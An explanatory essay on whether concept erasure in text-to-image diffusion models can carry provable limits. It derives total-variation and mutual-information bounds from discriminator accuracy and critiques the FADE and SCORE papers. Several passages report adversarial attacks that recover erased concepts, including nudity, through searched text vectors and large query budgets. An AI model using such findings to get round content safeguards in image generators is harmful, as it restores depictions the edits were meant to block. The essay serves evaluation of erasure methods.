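# Provable bounds on concept erasure in text-to-image models

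## What would a guarantee of concept erasure have to say?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can draw things that many people don't want them to, such as nudity, a private individual's face or a working artist's style. Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it no longer generates one chosen concept. Research on it dates mostly from 2023, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers prompt the edited model and count the images that still show the concept. There is less research on proving an upper limit on the probability that the concept appears. What such a limit must include depends on how the model makes an image.

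### From a prompt to a distribution of images

Most of this work concerns diffusion models and is usually tested on Stable Diffusion, which has three parts. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the surrounding words. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

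The prompt steers the denoising through cross-attention layers. In each one, the network computes a "query" vector for each region of the unfinished image, and two matrices, W_k and W_v, turn each word's vector into a "key" and a "value". The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the layer adds to the region.

A prompt fixes only a distribution of images, because the starting noise differs from run to run. Given "a photo of a dog in a park", one run may produce a terrier on a path, another a spaniel half out of frame, and an occasional run a park with no dog. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, write this distribution as p(x | y), the probability of image x given prompt y. Erasing "dog" means changing the distribution for every prompt that calls for a dog, and ideally for no other.

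### What an edit changes, and why it is approximate

Retraining on filtered data takes a lot of compute and can still leave the concept in the model. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put the compute for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way at 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes little compute, but anyone who has the model's code and weights can switch the filter off, so erasure methods change the weights themselves.

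Three methods recur in the literature. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which the same paper introduced, fine-tunes the denoising network so that, given the phrase "dog", its predictions point away from the direction the original model would have taken to draw one. UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), requires no training. It solves a least-squares problem for new matrices W_k and W_v that give "dog" the keys and values of a substitute, while changing those of a list of other concepts as little as possible. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar closed-form edit to remove traces of the concept from neighbouring words, then trains a small add-on module for each concept and merges up to 100 of them. ESD and UCE are still standard baselines, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing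 Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

None of these procedures sets the probability of a dog to zero, or to any other stated number. ESD comes closest to having such a target. It aims at a new distribution of the form

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

where P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that image x shows concept c, and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose η = 1, and compare an image that the model rates as a dog with probability 0.9 to one that it rates at 0.001. The division shifts the odds between them by a factor of 900 in favour of the second. That is a large shift, but the dog image keeps some probability even if training hits the target exactly. In practice training only approaches it, through 1,000 small updates on a short description of the concept. UCE minimises squared distances between vectors, and a small distance between vectors does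 not convert into a known number of dogs.

The general reason, according to Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, is that the edits adjust weights or text vectors locally around the concept, which makes it hard to work out mathematically how the model behaves nearby. An experiment in the MACE paper illustrates what "nearby" can mean. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt. The model still drew a puppy, because the remaining vectors had absorbed enough information about it. An edit that acts only on the word's own vector would leave the model able to draw the concept from the other vectors.

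### Generation probability

The quantity to bound is the generation probability, the chance that an image shows the concept. Written out for an edited model,

p = Pr[D(x) = 1], with y drawn from Q and x drawn from p(x | y)

Here Q is a distribution over prompts and D is a concept detector (a classifier or human judge) that returns 1 if the finished image shows the concept. The number p is undefined until the model, the prompt distribution, the detector and the way the sampler draws its noise are all fixed, and changing any of the four can change p a great deal.

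Erasure is supposed to change the model. To test erasure of the English springer, a breed of spaniel, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images from the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and ran a standard image classifier on them. The classifier recognised a springer in 92.5% of the original model's images and in 6.2% after ESD. The UCE paper reports 0.2% on the same test. Each figure estimates p for one prompt and one classifier.

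The same edit can look much more or less effective depending on which prompts are used to test it. In the MACE experiments, Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase "automobile". The detector still found an automobile in 4.7% of images when the prompts used that word, and in 37.3% when they used three synonyms instead. Similarly, a Q that contains only the word "dog" leaves "puppy" and "hound" untested.

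The detector matters as much. The springer test counted an image only when "English springer" was the classifier's first choice, so a clear image of a Labrador would have counted as a successful erasure. That is reasonable if the concept is the breed, but if the concept is "dog", the detector has to accept every breed, and someone has to decide whether wolves and cartoon dogs count. A detection rate can also be low without any edit. The same classifier recognised a cassette player in only 15.6% of the images that the unedited model made for that prompt.

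Finally, a guarantee has to account for noise. A generation probability normally refers to one image made with fresh noise by a stated sampling procedure, and it can change if the procedure does. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) added extra noise after each denoising step. For UCE, the rate at which classifiers found the erased concept rose from 4.4% to 21.9%. Part of that rise comes from selection, because they ran the procedure several times and kept the image closest to the concept, but users can do that too. If each image has a 1% chance of showing a dog, a user who makes 100 independent images has about a 63% chance of getting at least one dog.

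### Average and worst case

Fu and colleagues say an erased model should no longer generate the concept "in response to any prompt". Their tests use 50 prompts per concept and report an average, which falls far short of showing that no prompt produces the concept.

Suppose Q consists of 1,000 equally likely dog prompts and the generation probability is 1%. Every prompt might yield a dog 1% of the time, or ten prompts might always yield a dog and the other 990 never do. The average over prompts is 1% in both cases, but the maximum is 1% in the first and 100% in the second. In the second case, a tester who picks 50 prompts at random will miss all ten bad ones about 60% of the time.

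An average limits how many bad prompts there can be. If the average is b, then at most a share b/t of the prompts (weighted by Q) can have a generation probability of t or more. With b = 1%, at most 20 of the 1,000 prompts can produce a dog at least half the time. But the bound for any single prompt is 1,000 × b = 10, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. The average would have to fall to 0.05% to rule out even one prompt that produces a dog more than half the time. The bound also doesn't cover prompts outside Q.

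Concentrated failures of this kind occur. Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in 4.4% of UCE's images under ordinary prompts, averaged over the concepts they tested. When they used Textual Inversion, which searches for a text vector that makes the model produce a concept, the rate rose to 71.2%. A model can therefore have a low average failure rate even though some inputs recover the concept most of the time. These vectors need not correspond to anything a person could type, so the 71.2% figure does not measure the worst typed prompt.

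### The form of a guarantee

A complete guarantee therefore has the form "for prompts drawn from Q, detector D finds the concept with probability at most b, with confidence 1 − δ". For the dog, this could be "for prompts drawn uniformly from a published list of 1,000, a classifier that accepts any breed finds a dog in the edited model's image with probability at most 1%, with 95% confidence". This guarantee can hold even though the ten prompts always produce a dog. Excluding them requires replacing "for prompts drawn from Q" with "for every prompt in the set", which is much harder to establish.

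The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound, not the share of images that show a dog. If the tester estimates p from a random sample, the sample may be unrepresentative, and δ limits how often the procedure would produce a false bound. A purely mathematical derivation would need no δ. Mansi and colleagues start with this exact version of the problem but call it intractable, since it would require checking a continuous range of text vectors and all of the sampler's noise with a perfect judge of the images. They relax the requirement and certify an upper bound computed from samples at a stated confidence. Fu and colleagues instead obtain b using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

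The guarantee has to name the detector because the bound covers only what the detector can find. If the detector misses at most a fraction m of the images that show a dog, the true probability of a dog is at most b/(1 − m). With b = 1% and m = 20%, that is 1.25%. This correction is small, but it requires m to be measured on images like those the edited model makes. Edited models may well produce odd, half-erased dogs that a classifier trained on photographs overlooks.

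The guarantee also doesn't cover damage to the rest of the model. A program that returned a grey rectangle for every prompt would satisfy it with b = 0. Real edits do milder damage. When ESD erased "French horn", the classifier's accuracy on images of nine other classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. A bound on the concept is therefore useful only alongside some measurement of how much the edit damaged the rest of the model.

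Papers on erasure more often report an attack success rate, the share of a finite set of adversarial prompts that still produce the concept. A low rate is not a bound. Adversarial prompts are found by search rather than sampled at random from Q, so their success rate does not estimate the average. It does not limit the maximum either, because a longer search may find a worse prompt. Mansi and colleagues tested this on versions of SD-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion, from which they had erased sexual content. They ran three kinds of attack with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the success rate rose from 0% to 65% against UCE and from 0% to 8% against ESD. The curves had not levelled off at 10,000 queries, so even the highest figures mostly reflect how long the search ran.

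Certified machine unlearning offers a guarantee that is less relevant to concept erasure than it sounds. Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if particular training examples had never been in the data, and certified versions bound the statistical distance between the edited model's parameters and those of a model retrained without the examples. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes this from concept erasure, which concerns what the model can depict. The owner of a photograph of a dog may want its influence removed but not mind if the model still draws dogs. A data-removal guarantee is of little help to someone who wants no dogs, because the model may have learned the concept from a large and unknown part of its training set. Even if the edited model perfectly matched a retrained one, the retrained model might still depict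 the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was retrained on filtered data, still produced nudity.

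## How does classifier accuracy become a bound on the concept's probability?

The argument from total variation distance starts with a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose between a prompt that asks for a dog and a similar prompt that doesn't, gives the chosen prompt to the edited model, and shows the image to a classifier, which has to guess which kind of prompt produced it. If even the best possible classifier is right only slightly more than half the time, the two kinds of prompt must lead to nearly the same images, so dogs can't be much more common after one than after the other. Fu and colleagues use this reasoning in the FADE paper to turn a classifier's accuracy into a limit on the generation probability. The mathematics comes from hypothesis testing, the part of statistics concerned with deciding which of two distributions produced an observation.

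### Total variation distance

The game needs two sets of prompts. Concept prompts ask for the concept, and neutral prompts are the same except that they omit the concept or replace it with something generic. For example, to erase "airplane", Fu and colleagues pair "a photo of a [airplane]" with "a photo of an object". Let P1 be the distribution of images that the edited model makes from a randomly chosen concept prompt, and P0 the distribution it makes from a randomly chosen neutral prompt. Both distributions average over the choice of prompt and the starting noise.

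The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap in probability that any event can show:

TV = max over events E of |P1(E) − P0(E)|

An event here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a dog" or "is mostly green". TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same image.

For example, suppose every image is one of three kinds, and once you know an image's kind, its other details give no more information about the prompt.

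| Kind of image | After concept prompts (P1) | After neutral prompts (P0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 5% | 1% | +4 points |
| An empty kennel | 15% | 9% | +6 points |
| Neither | 80% | 90% | −10 points |

The event with the largest gap is "a dog or an empty kennel", which has probability 20% under one distribution and 10% under the other, so TV is 0.1. The event "a dog" has a gap of only 0.04. TV measures the gap for the worst event, which may not be the event of interest.

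### From accuracy to distance

Any classifier in the guessing game answers "concept" for some set A of images and "neutral" for the rest. After a concept prompt it is right with probability P1(A), and after a neutral prompt with probability 1 − P0(A). Each kind of prompt comes up half the time, so

accuracy = ½ P1(A) + ½ (1 − P0(A)) = ½ + ½ [P1(A) − P0(A)]

The best classifier chooses A to make the bracket as large as possible. Each image x in A adds P1(x) − P0(x) to it, so the best A contains exactly those images that are more likely after a concept prompt. The largest value of the bracket is TV. (The absolute value in the definition makes no difference, because replacing an event by its opposite only changes the sign of the gap.) This gives

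Bayes-optimal accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

TV = 2 × (Bayes-optimal accuracy) − 1

In the example, the best classifier answers "concept" when it sees a dog or a kennel. It is right for 20% of the images from concept prompts and 90% of those from neutral prompts, so its average accuracy is 55% and TV is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* states the equivalent result that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV.

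The formula requires equal priors, so both kinds of prompt must be equally likely. If nine out of ten prompts asked for a dog, a classifier could score 90% by always answering "concept", even if P1 and P0 were identical. Fu and colleagues typically train with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, so this condition is easy to meet. The Bayes-optimal accuracy is much harder to know, because a trained discriminator may fall short of it.

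### From distance to the concept

The images in which a concept detector finds a dog form an event like any other, so the gap for that event can't exceed TV. Rearranged, this is the bound on the concept:

P1(concept) ≤ P0(concept) + TV

The same conclusion follows directly from the game, since a concept detector can be used as a classifier. Suppose a detector finds dogs 30 percentage points more often after concept prompts than after neutral ones. A player who answers "concept" whenever the detector finds a dog, and "neutral" otherwise, would be right 65% of the time. If no player can beat 55%, the difference can't be more than 10 points. This holds for every detector, including human judges and classifiers not yet built.

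Fu and colleagues give the example of 55% accuracy, which implies a TV of at most 0.1, and conclude that the concept's appearance is "very limited". The bound depends on how often the concept appears in images from neutral prompts. If 1% of those images show a dog, at most 11% of images from concept prompts do. The table gives the bound for other accuracies, using the same 1% rate for neutral prompts.

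| Bayes-optimal accuracy | TV | Upper bound on dogs after concept prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 52% | 0.04 | 5% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 11% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 51% |

These bounds are the tightest possible given only accuracy and P0(concept). For example, if a model's concept prompts produce the same images as its neutral prompts, except that a dog replaces something else in 10% of all images, its TV is exactly 0.1 and dogs appear 11% of the time, matching the bound. The model with the kennels has the same TV, but only 5% of its images show a dog, so the true probability may be well below the bound.

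A guaranteed limit of 11% is weak, because UCE, an erasure method with no guarantee, has a lower average in ordinary tests. When Fu and colleagues erased ten everyday object classes one at a time, a classifier still found the object in 5.4% of UCE's images and 15.2% of ESD's. And because P1 is an average over prompts, some prompts could still produce a dog every time under the guarantee.

### The neutral prompts have to be clean

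TV limits only the difference between the two probabilities, so the bound is useful only if P0(concept) is small. Fu and colleagues argue that this probability will be "essentially 0" if the neutral prompts have no semantic connection to the concept. That is plausible for an artist's style or a named celebrity, but less so for concepts that appear in images without being prompted. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a related method called SCORE, describes such concepts as entangled with the rest of what the model draws, and gives the example of "dog", which is entangled with pets, other animals and outdoor scenes.

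Nudity is probably a harder case, because a model may produce it for ordinary prompts about people. If an edited model did so 8% of the time, the bound for prompts that ask for nudity would still be 8% even if no classifier could tell images from the two kinds of prompt apart. A model that drew a dog in response to every prompt would have a TV of 0 and pass the test perfectly. P0(concept) therefore has to come from the edited model, since the edit may have changed its responses to neutral prompts. FADE's training includes a term that discourages such changes, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on P0(concept).

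Choosing neutral prompts further from the concept doesn't solve the problem. If the neutral prompts all describe people in winter coats, P0(nudity) should be tiny, but TV can be small only if the model also draws people in winter coats when someone asks for nudity. If the edited model drew people in swimsuits instead, its images would be easy to tell apart from the neutral ones, and the bound would be too high to be useful. Neutral prompts that closely match the concept prompts make a low TV more achievable, but they also make the neutral images more likely to contain the concept.

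Estimating P0(concept) requires a detector and a sample of images, and anyone who has those can also run the detector on images from concept prompts to estimate P1(concept) directly. For a single fixed detector, this is simpler than using the TV bound and will often give a tighter answer. On the mathematics alone, I think the best argument for TV is that it also covers things the detector misses. Neutral prompts are unlikely to produce odd, half-erased dogs, so if TV is 0.1, such dogs can appear in at most slightly more than 10% of the images from concept prompts, whether or not the detector recognises them.

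### Rare events

Adding a fixed amount to a probability matters much more when the probability is tiny than when it is large. Suppose the concept is a private individual's face, which neutral prompts produce once in a million images. With a TV of 0.1, concept prompts could produce it about once in ten images, or 100,000 times as often.

Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would require a Bayes-optimal accuracy of about 50.05%. Even for one known classifier, it takes about a million test images to reduce the standard error of the measured accuracy to 0.05 percentage points, and a tester would want the error to be several times smaller than the effect. So the bound is much better for showing that a concept is uncommon than that it almost never appears.

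A guarantee of the form P1(E) ≤ k × P0(E) would be more useful, because an event that is rare after neutral prompts would have to stay rare after concept prompts, but a small TV does not provide a useful factor k. Differential privacy, a standard way of limiting what a program's output reveals about any one person's data, uses guarantees of roughly this form. In the SCORE paper, Fu and colleagues draw the comparison with differential privacy only for the case where P1 and P0 are identical.

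### Indistinguishable images are sufficient, not necessary

If P0(concept) and TV are both small, the concept must be rare, but a concept can also be rare when TV is large. For example, a model that returned a grey square for every dog prompt and handled every other prompt normally would never draw a dog on request. But a classifier could guess correctly almost every time by looking for grey squares. TV would be close to 1, so the bound would guarantee only that the probability of a dog is at most 1.

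More sensible edits have the same problem. An edit that turned every requested dog into a cat would erase dogs, but its outputs would still be easy to distinguish from those for "an object in a park", because few of those contain cats. Real methods can also reach low rates of the erased concept without aiming for indistinguishability. Neither MACE nor ANT, which steers the denoising process away from the concept, trains against a discriminator, yet in the object tests by Fu and colleagues, the classifier detected the erased object in 2.1% of MACE's images and 0.9% of ANT's.

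The classifier may be relying on cats, a change in background or a slight loss of sharpness, so high accuracy is not evidence that erasure has failed. To get the guarantee, a developer must also remove all these differences, including ones no user would object to.

### What accuracy says about mutual information

Fu and colleagues describe the aim of FADE as minimising mutual information, and the SCORE paper describes its aim the same way. Let C be 1 if the prompt was a concept prompt and 0 if it was neutral. Before anyone sees the image X, both values are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about C. The mutual information I(C;X) is the average amount by which seeing the image reduces that uncertainty. It ranges from 0, if the image reveals nothing about C, to 1 bit, if the image always reveals C.

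Accuracy alone does not determine I(C;X), but it does confine it to a range. Write e for the error rate of the best possible classifier, so that e = 1 − accuracy, and H for the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Then, with equal priors,

1 − H(e) ≤ I(C;X) ≤ 1 − 2e

when the unit is bits. For logarithms to another base, the limits are log 2 − H(e) and (1 − 2e) log 2, with H in the same base.

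The lower limit comes from Fano's inequality. *Quantum information theory* derives it from the information still needed to determine C once the classifier's guess is known. Because C has only two possible values, knowing whether the guess was wrong is enough. The uncertainty about that is at most H(e), so the uncertainty about C after seeing the image is also at most H(e). C started with one bit of uncertainty, so the image provides at least 1 − H(e) bits of information about it.

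For the upper limit, if the best guess on an image is wrong with probability r, which is at most ½, the uncertainty remaining after seeing that image is H(r). Between r = 0 and r = ½, the graph of H lies on or above the straight line from 0 to 1, so H(r) is at least 2r. Averaged over all images, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at least 2e, and the image removes at most 1 − 2e. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit this inequality to several earlier papers, including one by Hellman and Raviv. Since 1 − 2e equals TV, the mutual information in bits cannot exceed TV.

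For an accuracy of 55%, e is 0.45 and the range runs from about 0.007 to 0.1 bits. The best classifier can score 55% on two very different models, one at each end of this range, even though only the second draws dogs. In the first model, the images differ only in a faint tint, which appears in 55% of them after concept prompts and in 45% after neutral prompts. Each image is then only weak evidence of which kind of prompt produced it, and the information is 0.007 bits. In the second model, 90% of the images give no evidence of the kind of prompt, while the other 10% identify it with certainty, showing an unmistakable dog after every concept prompt and something equally distinctive after every neutral one. The information is then 0.1 bits.

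The SCORE paper states the upper limit incorrectly. It claims that the mutual information is at most log(1/(1 − 2e)) and that the information vanishes as e approaches 0.5, but this expression grows without limit as e approaches 0.5. At e = 0.45, it allows 3.3 bits of information about a coin toss that contains only one. At e = 0, where a perfect classifier has recovered the full bit, it gives 0, so the claimed inequality is false there. Fano's inequality puts a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, and therefore a floor under the information, but the proof treats the result as a ceiling on the information. The information does still vanish as the best accuracy approaches chance, which follows from the correct limit of 1 − 2e.

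In the FADE paper, Fu and colleagues cite a different inequality, that mutual information is at most the KL divergence from P1 to P0, which is the average log-ratio of P1's probabilities to P0's over images from P1. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't turn classifier accuracy into a bound on the concept's probability, because accuracy doesn't limit KL divergence. If 1% of the images from concept prompts are of a kind that neutral prompts never produce, the KL divergence is infinite, even though TV may be only 0.01.

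A limit on mutual information also limits how often the concept can appear, though even a small number of bits can allow a noticeable increase. If a developer could show that I(C;X) is at most 0.01 bits, Fano's inequality would limit TV to about 0.12. If neutral prompts show a dog 1% of the time, the event bound would then allow dogs in nearly 13% of the images from concept prompts. Applying the information limit directly to the detector gives a tighter bound, because its verdict can't contain more information about the prompt than the image does. A rise in detected dogs from 1% to 13% would require more than 0.04 bits, and 0.01 bits allows a rise only to about 4.8%. For uncommon concepts, a limit on information can therefore be more useful than the TV bound derived from it, but a developer would need to establish it without relying on classifier accuracy, since an accuracy of 55% rules out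 only values above 0.1 bits.

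## How do adversarial erasure methods pursue this bound?

The bound is low only when the best possible classifier does little better than guessing. Adversarial erasure methods are designed to bring this about, unlike ESD, UCE and MACE. They train a discriminator to tell images made from concept prompts apart from images made from neutral prompts, and they train the image model to make the discriminator fail. The technique comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make pictures that another can't distinguish from photographs. In erasure, the images from neutral prompts take the place of the photographs.

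### A discriminator for single denoising steps

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, used adversarial training to erase concepts with a method called DoCo. To erase "Grumpy Cat", a cat known from internet memes, they pair it with the broader concept "cat". They add noise to images from the original model, and the network being edited removes one step of that noise, guided by one of the two phrases. A discriminator then predicts which phrase was used from the partly denoised result. They chose single steps because a finished image takes many steps to produce, which makes it hard to train on directly.

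After Wu and colleagues used DoCo to erase the cartoon dog Snoopy, a classifier built on CLIP (a model that scores how well a picture matches a text) recognised him in 35.8% of images, down from 93.0%. With ESD, it recognised him in 38.6%. After they used DoCo to erase Van Gogh's style, the text-to-image model failed to reproduce "Starry Night", which was not in the training prompts.

The papers on adversarial erasure methods state no limit on the concept's probability, and one doesn't follow directly from the TV argument. The two distributions in DoCo's game are of half-finished images, and small differences can add up over the steps. If the two phrases, given the same input, led to distributions with a TV of 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the distributions of finished images could differ by a TV of up to 0.5.

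### How FADE trains the model

FADE (Fair Adversarial Diffusion Erasure, July 2025) gives the discriminator finished images, as the bound requires. It is unrelated to the FADE method in *Fine Grained Erasure in Text to Image Diffusion based Foundation Models* (2025), which tries to erase a concept without harming closely related ones.

Training goes as follows:

1. The developer writes pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of an object".
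2. The current version of the model makes an image x_c from each concept prompt and an image x_n from each neutral prompt.
3. The discriminator takes a training step on these images, with the correct answers supplied.
4. The image model takes a training step that makes its concept images harder to recognise, while a second loss holds its behaviour on neutral prompts in place. Most of the change goes into a small set of weights.
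5. The loop repeats until the discriminator gives about 0.5 for both kinds of image on a separate set of prompts.

Sampling from the current model in step 2 matters because the distributions P1 and P0 change with every update. A discriminator trained once on the original model's dogs would soon rely on the wrong features. FADE therefore first trains the discriminator for a few epochs on the model's initial outputs, then updates both networks together, with learning rates meant to keep the discriminator close to optimal for the current model. A run takes about two hours on one GPU.

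Write d(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x came from a concept prompt. Its loss is

L_disc = −E[log d(x_c)] − E[log(1 − d(x_n))]

where E is an average over images. The loss is small when d is near 1 for concept images and near 0 for neutral ones. The image model's removal loss turns the first goal around:

L_rem = −E[log(1 − d(x_c))]

With natural logarithms, an image that the discriminator scores at 0.9 gives the model a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 0.11 for a score of 0.1. The model lowers its loss by removing whatever let the discriminator identify the prompt, whether that was a dog, a kennel or a tint.

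On its own, the removal loss would allow a model to draw grey rectangles for every prompt, since no discriminator could tell those apart. The full objective is therefore

L_total = L_rem + λ L_pres

The preservation loss L_pres penalises departures from the original model's denoising on neutral prompts, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. FADE protects unrelated concepts by concentrating the updates on "salient" weights, rather than through a separate loss term. To find these weights, the developer generates images of the concept and ranks the weights by how strongly a concept-related loss responds to each one. Many of the highest-ranked weights are in the cross-attention layers that process the concept's word. When Fu and colleagues updated all the weights to erase "airplane", the prompt "a photo of a bird" sometimes produced odd images. This happened less when they restricted the updates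 to salient weights.

Diffusion models usually run with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by a chosen factor. FADE's training uses a moderate factor, such as 2, while users commonly run Stable Diffusion at around 7.5. Any guarantee obtained at the training factor may not hold at the higher one, because the distributions P1 and P0 change with the factor and a discriminator that was at chance in training could then do better.

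### What FADE's theorem proves

The best possible discriminator, d*, reports the true probability that an image came from a concept prompt. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, that is

d*(x) = P1(x) / (P1(x) + P0(x))

If P1 and P0 are identical, d* is 0.5 for every image and the removal loss is −log 0.5 = log 2, or about 0.693. FADE states in Theorem 5.1 that this is the lowest removal loss the model can reach against d*, and that when the model reaches it, the mutual information between the kind of prompt and the image is zero.

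The paper gives a sketch of a proof. If the distributions differ, d* beats chance, so the model still has something to gain by making them more alike. That explains the direction of training but doesn't quite show that the loss must then exceed log 2. A short calculation does. Putting d* into the removal loss gives

L_rem − log 2 = E[ log( ½(P1(x) + P0(x)) / P0(x) ) ], with x drawn from P1

The average of two numbers is at least their geometric mean, so the logarithm is at least ½ log(P1(x)/P0(x)). Averaged over P1, that is half the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts the KL divergence at 2 TV² or more when the logarithms are natural. Together,

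L_rem − log 2 ≥ ½ KL(P1‖P0) ≥ TV²

The loss can therefore equal log 2 only if P1 = P0, as stated in the theorem. The inequality also applies to models whose loss is close to log 2, since TV is at most the square root of the loss's excess over log 2. It guarantees a TV of 0.1 or less only if the removal loss against d* is no higher than 0.703.

The removal loss gives a looser bound on TV than accuracy does. In the earlier example with dogs and empty kennels, accuracy gives the true TV of 0.1, while the removal loss against d* is about 0.745, which only shows that TV is at most 0.23. But the loss also limits the KL divergence, which accuracy can't do, and this makes it possible to use the inequality between mutual information and KL divergence that the FADE paper cites. The mutual information, measured in nats, is at most twice the excess.

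All of this applies to d*, and a trained discriminator may be much worse. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image gives a removal loss of log 2 whatever the model generates. The loss can also fall below log 2 if the model has been trained to generate images that a weak discriminator misclassifies, so a low training loss alone is not evidence that the concept has been erased.

The theorem also describes an optimum without showing that training reaches it. In principle the two losses don't conflict, since a model that treated "a photo of a dog" exactly like "a photo of an object", and didn't change its output for the latter, would minimise both. For any given concept, it is an open question whether changing a limited set of weights can produce such a model. Fu and colleagues also stop training before full convergence to protect image quality, so they use the calculation from 55% accuracy,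 which covers a model that has not reached the optimum.

### What SCORE changes

SCORE (Secure and Concept-Oriented Robust Erasure), from September 2025, follows the same plan. Fu and colleagues again generate images from paired prompts, train a discriminator on them, preserve the model's behaviour on neutral prompts and restrict the updates to salient weights. The main change is to the adversarial loss, which now has two sides:

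L_adv = −E[log(1 − d(x_c))] − E[log d(x_n)]

The first term is FADE's removal loss. The second rewards the model when the discriminator misclassifies neutral images as concept images. Against d*, the argument above applies to each term separately, so the minimum is 2 log 2, again reached only when P1 = P0.

The new term has a possible side effect. While the model can still draw dogs on request, it can make neutral images resemble concept images by putting dogs into them. That would lower TV while raising P0(concept), and the bound needs both to be small. Only the preservation loss opposes this, and it has a weight of λ = 0.1. In SCORE it is

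L_traj = E‖ε_new(z_t, y_n, t) − ε_old(z_t, y_n, t)‖², for t < T₀

Here z_t is the noisy image at step t, y_n is a neutral prompt, and ε_new and ε_old are the edited and original networks' predictions of the noise. The paper describes this as protecting the early part of denoising, but in its notation t counts down from T to 0 and T₀ is 0.3T, so the formula covers the last 30%. Either the text or the formula is wrong. The difference matters because a picture's overall composition usually settles early, which is when a dog would enter a neutral scene.

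SCORE updates only the top 5% of weights, ranked by |w × ∂L_adv/∂w|, the size of each weight multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to it. The algorithm, as Fu and colleagues write it, ranks the weights once, before the discriminator's first training step. The gradient used for the ranking therefore depends on a discriminator that has not yet learned to distinguish the two kinds of image, so it may not reliably show where the concept is stored.

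The algorithm also doesn't specify how to use the discriminator's output on a finished image to update the model's weights through dozens of denoising steps. Wu and colleagues worked on single steps because of this difficulty. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* does pass gradients back through every generation step, training on the distance between distributions of final outputs, but it doesn't base a bound on a discriminator's accuracy. This approach normally takes much more memory or computation than training on single steps, yet the SCORE paper reports that its method needs only 1.3 to 1.6 times the total resources of ESD.

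SCORE also adds more than a dozen theorems on subjects such as convergence, sample size and combinations of concepts. One of them is the faulty limit on mutual information.

### Reported results

The FADE experiments covered the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small labelled photographs), ten celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles. Fu and colleagues wrote 50 prompts for each concept and ran an automatic detector on the resulting images. They used an image classifier for objects, face recognition for celebrities and CLIP for styles. The table shows how often the detectors still found the concept in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

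| Method | Objects | Celebrities | Explicit content | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| ESD | 15.2% | 18.7% | 12.4% | 20.5% |
| UCE | 5.4% | 10.3% | 8.1% | 15.0% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| ANT | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| FADE | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If the figures are right, FADE erases concepts more thoroughly than the other methods. But the figures are measured on test prompts and don't come from the bound. The 0.0% for objects means no detections in 500 images. If those images were independent draws, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. For any single class, with 50 images, it could be as high as nearly 6%.

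Some of the object figures are hard to reconcile with the design. A rate measured on 500 images must be a multiple of 0.2%, so the 2.1% for MACE, 0.9% for ANT and 99.1% for the original model must come from a different number of images. The zero is also surprising, because a standard CIFAR-10 classifier has to assign every image to one of its ten classes, even if none fits. FADE tries to make the images from "a photo of a dog" look like those from "a photo of an object", and the classifier would probably label a few of them as dogs.

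Fu and colleagues do describe such confusion in a separate test, in which they erased all ten classes at once and the average rate was 1.1%. They explain that a prompt for a cat sometimes produced a dog, which the classifier could mistake for a cat. But "dog" was also an erased class, so if this explanation is right, the model was still drawing a class that erasure should have removed.

Fu and colleagues report an overall rate of 0.4% for SCORE, compared with 1.2% for ANT, 2.4% for MACE and 15.2% for ESD. SCORE's overall row, including the two measures of image quality and the combined score, is identical to its row in a later table for CIFAR-10 objects alone, so the "overall" figure may cover only objects. The paper describes the results for celebrities, explicit content and styles but doesn't give separate concept rates for them. When the researchers erased 50 concepts together, SCORE's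 rate was 1.5%, compared with 3.9% for ANT and 5.2% for MACE.

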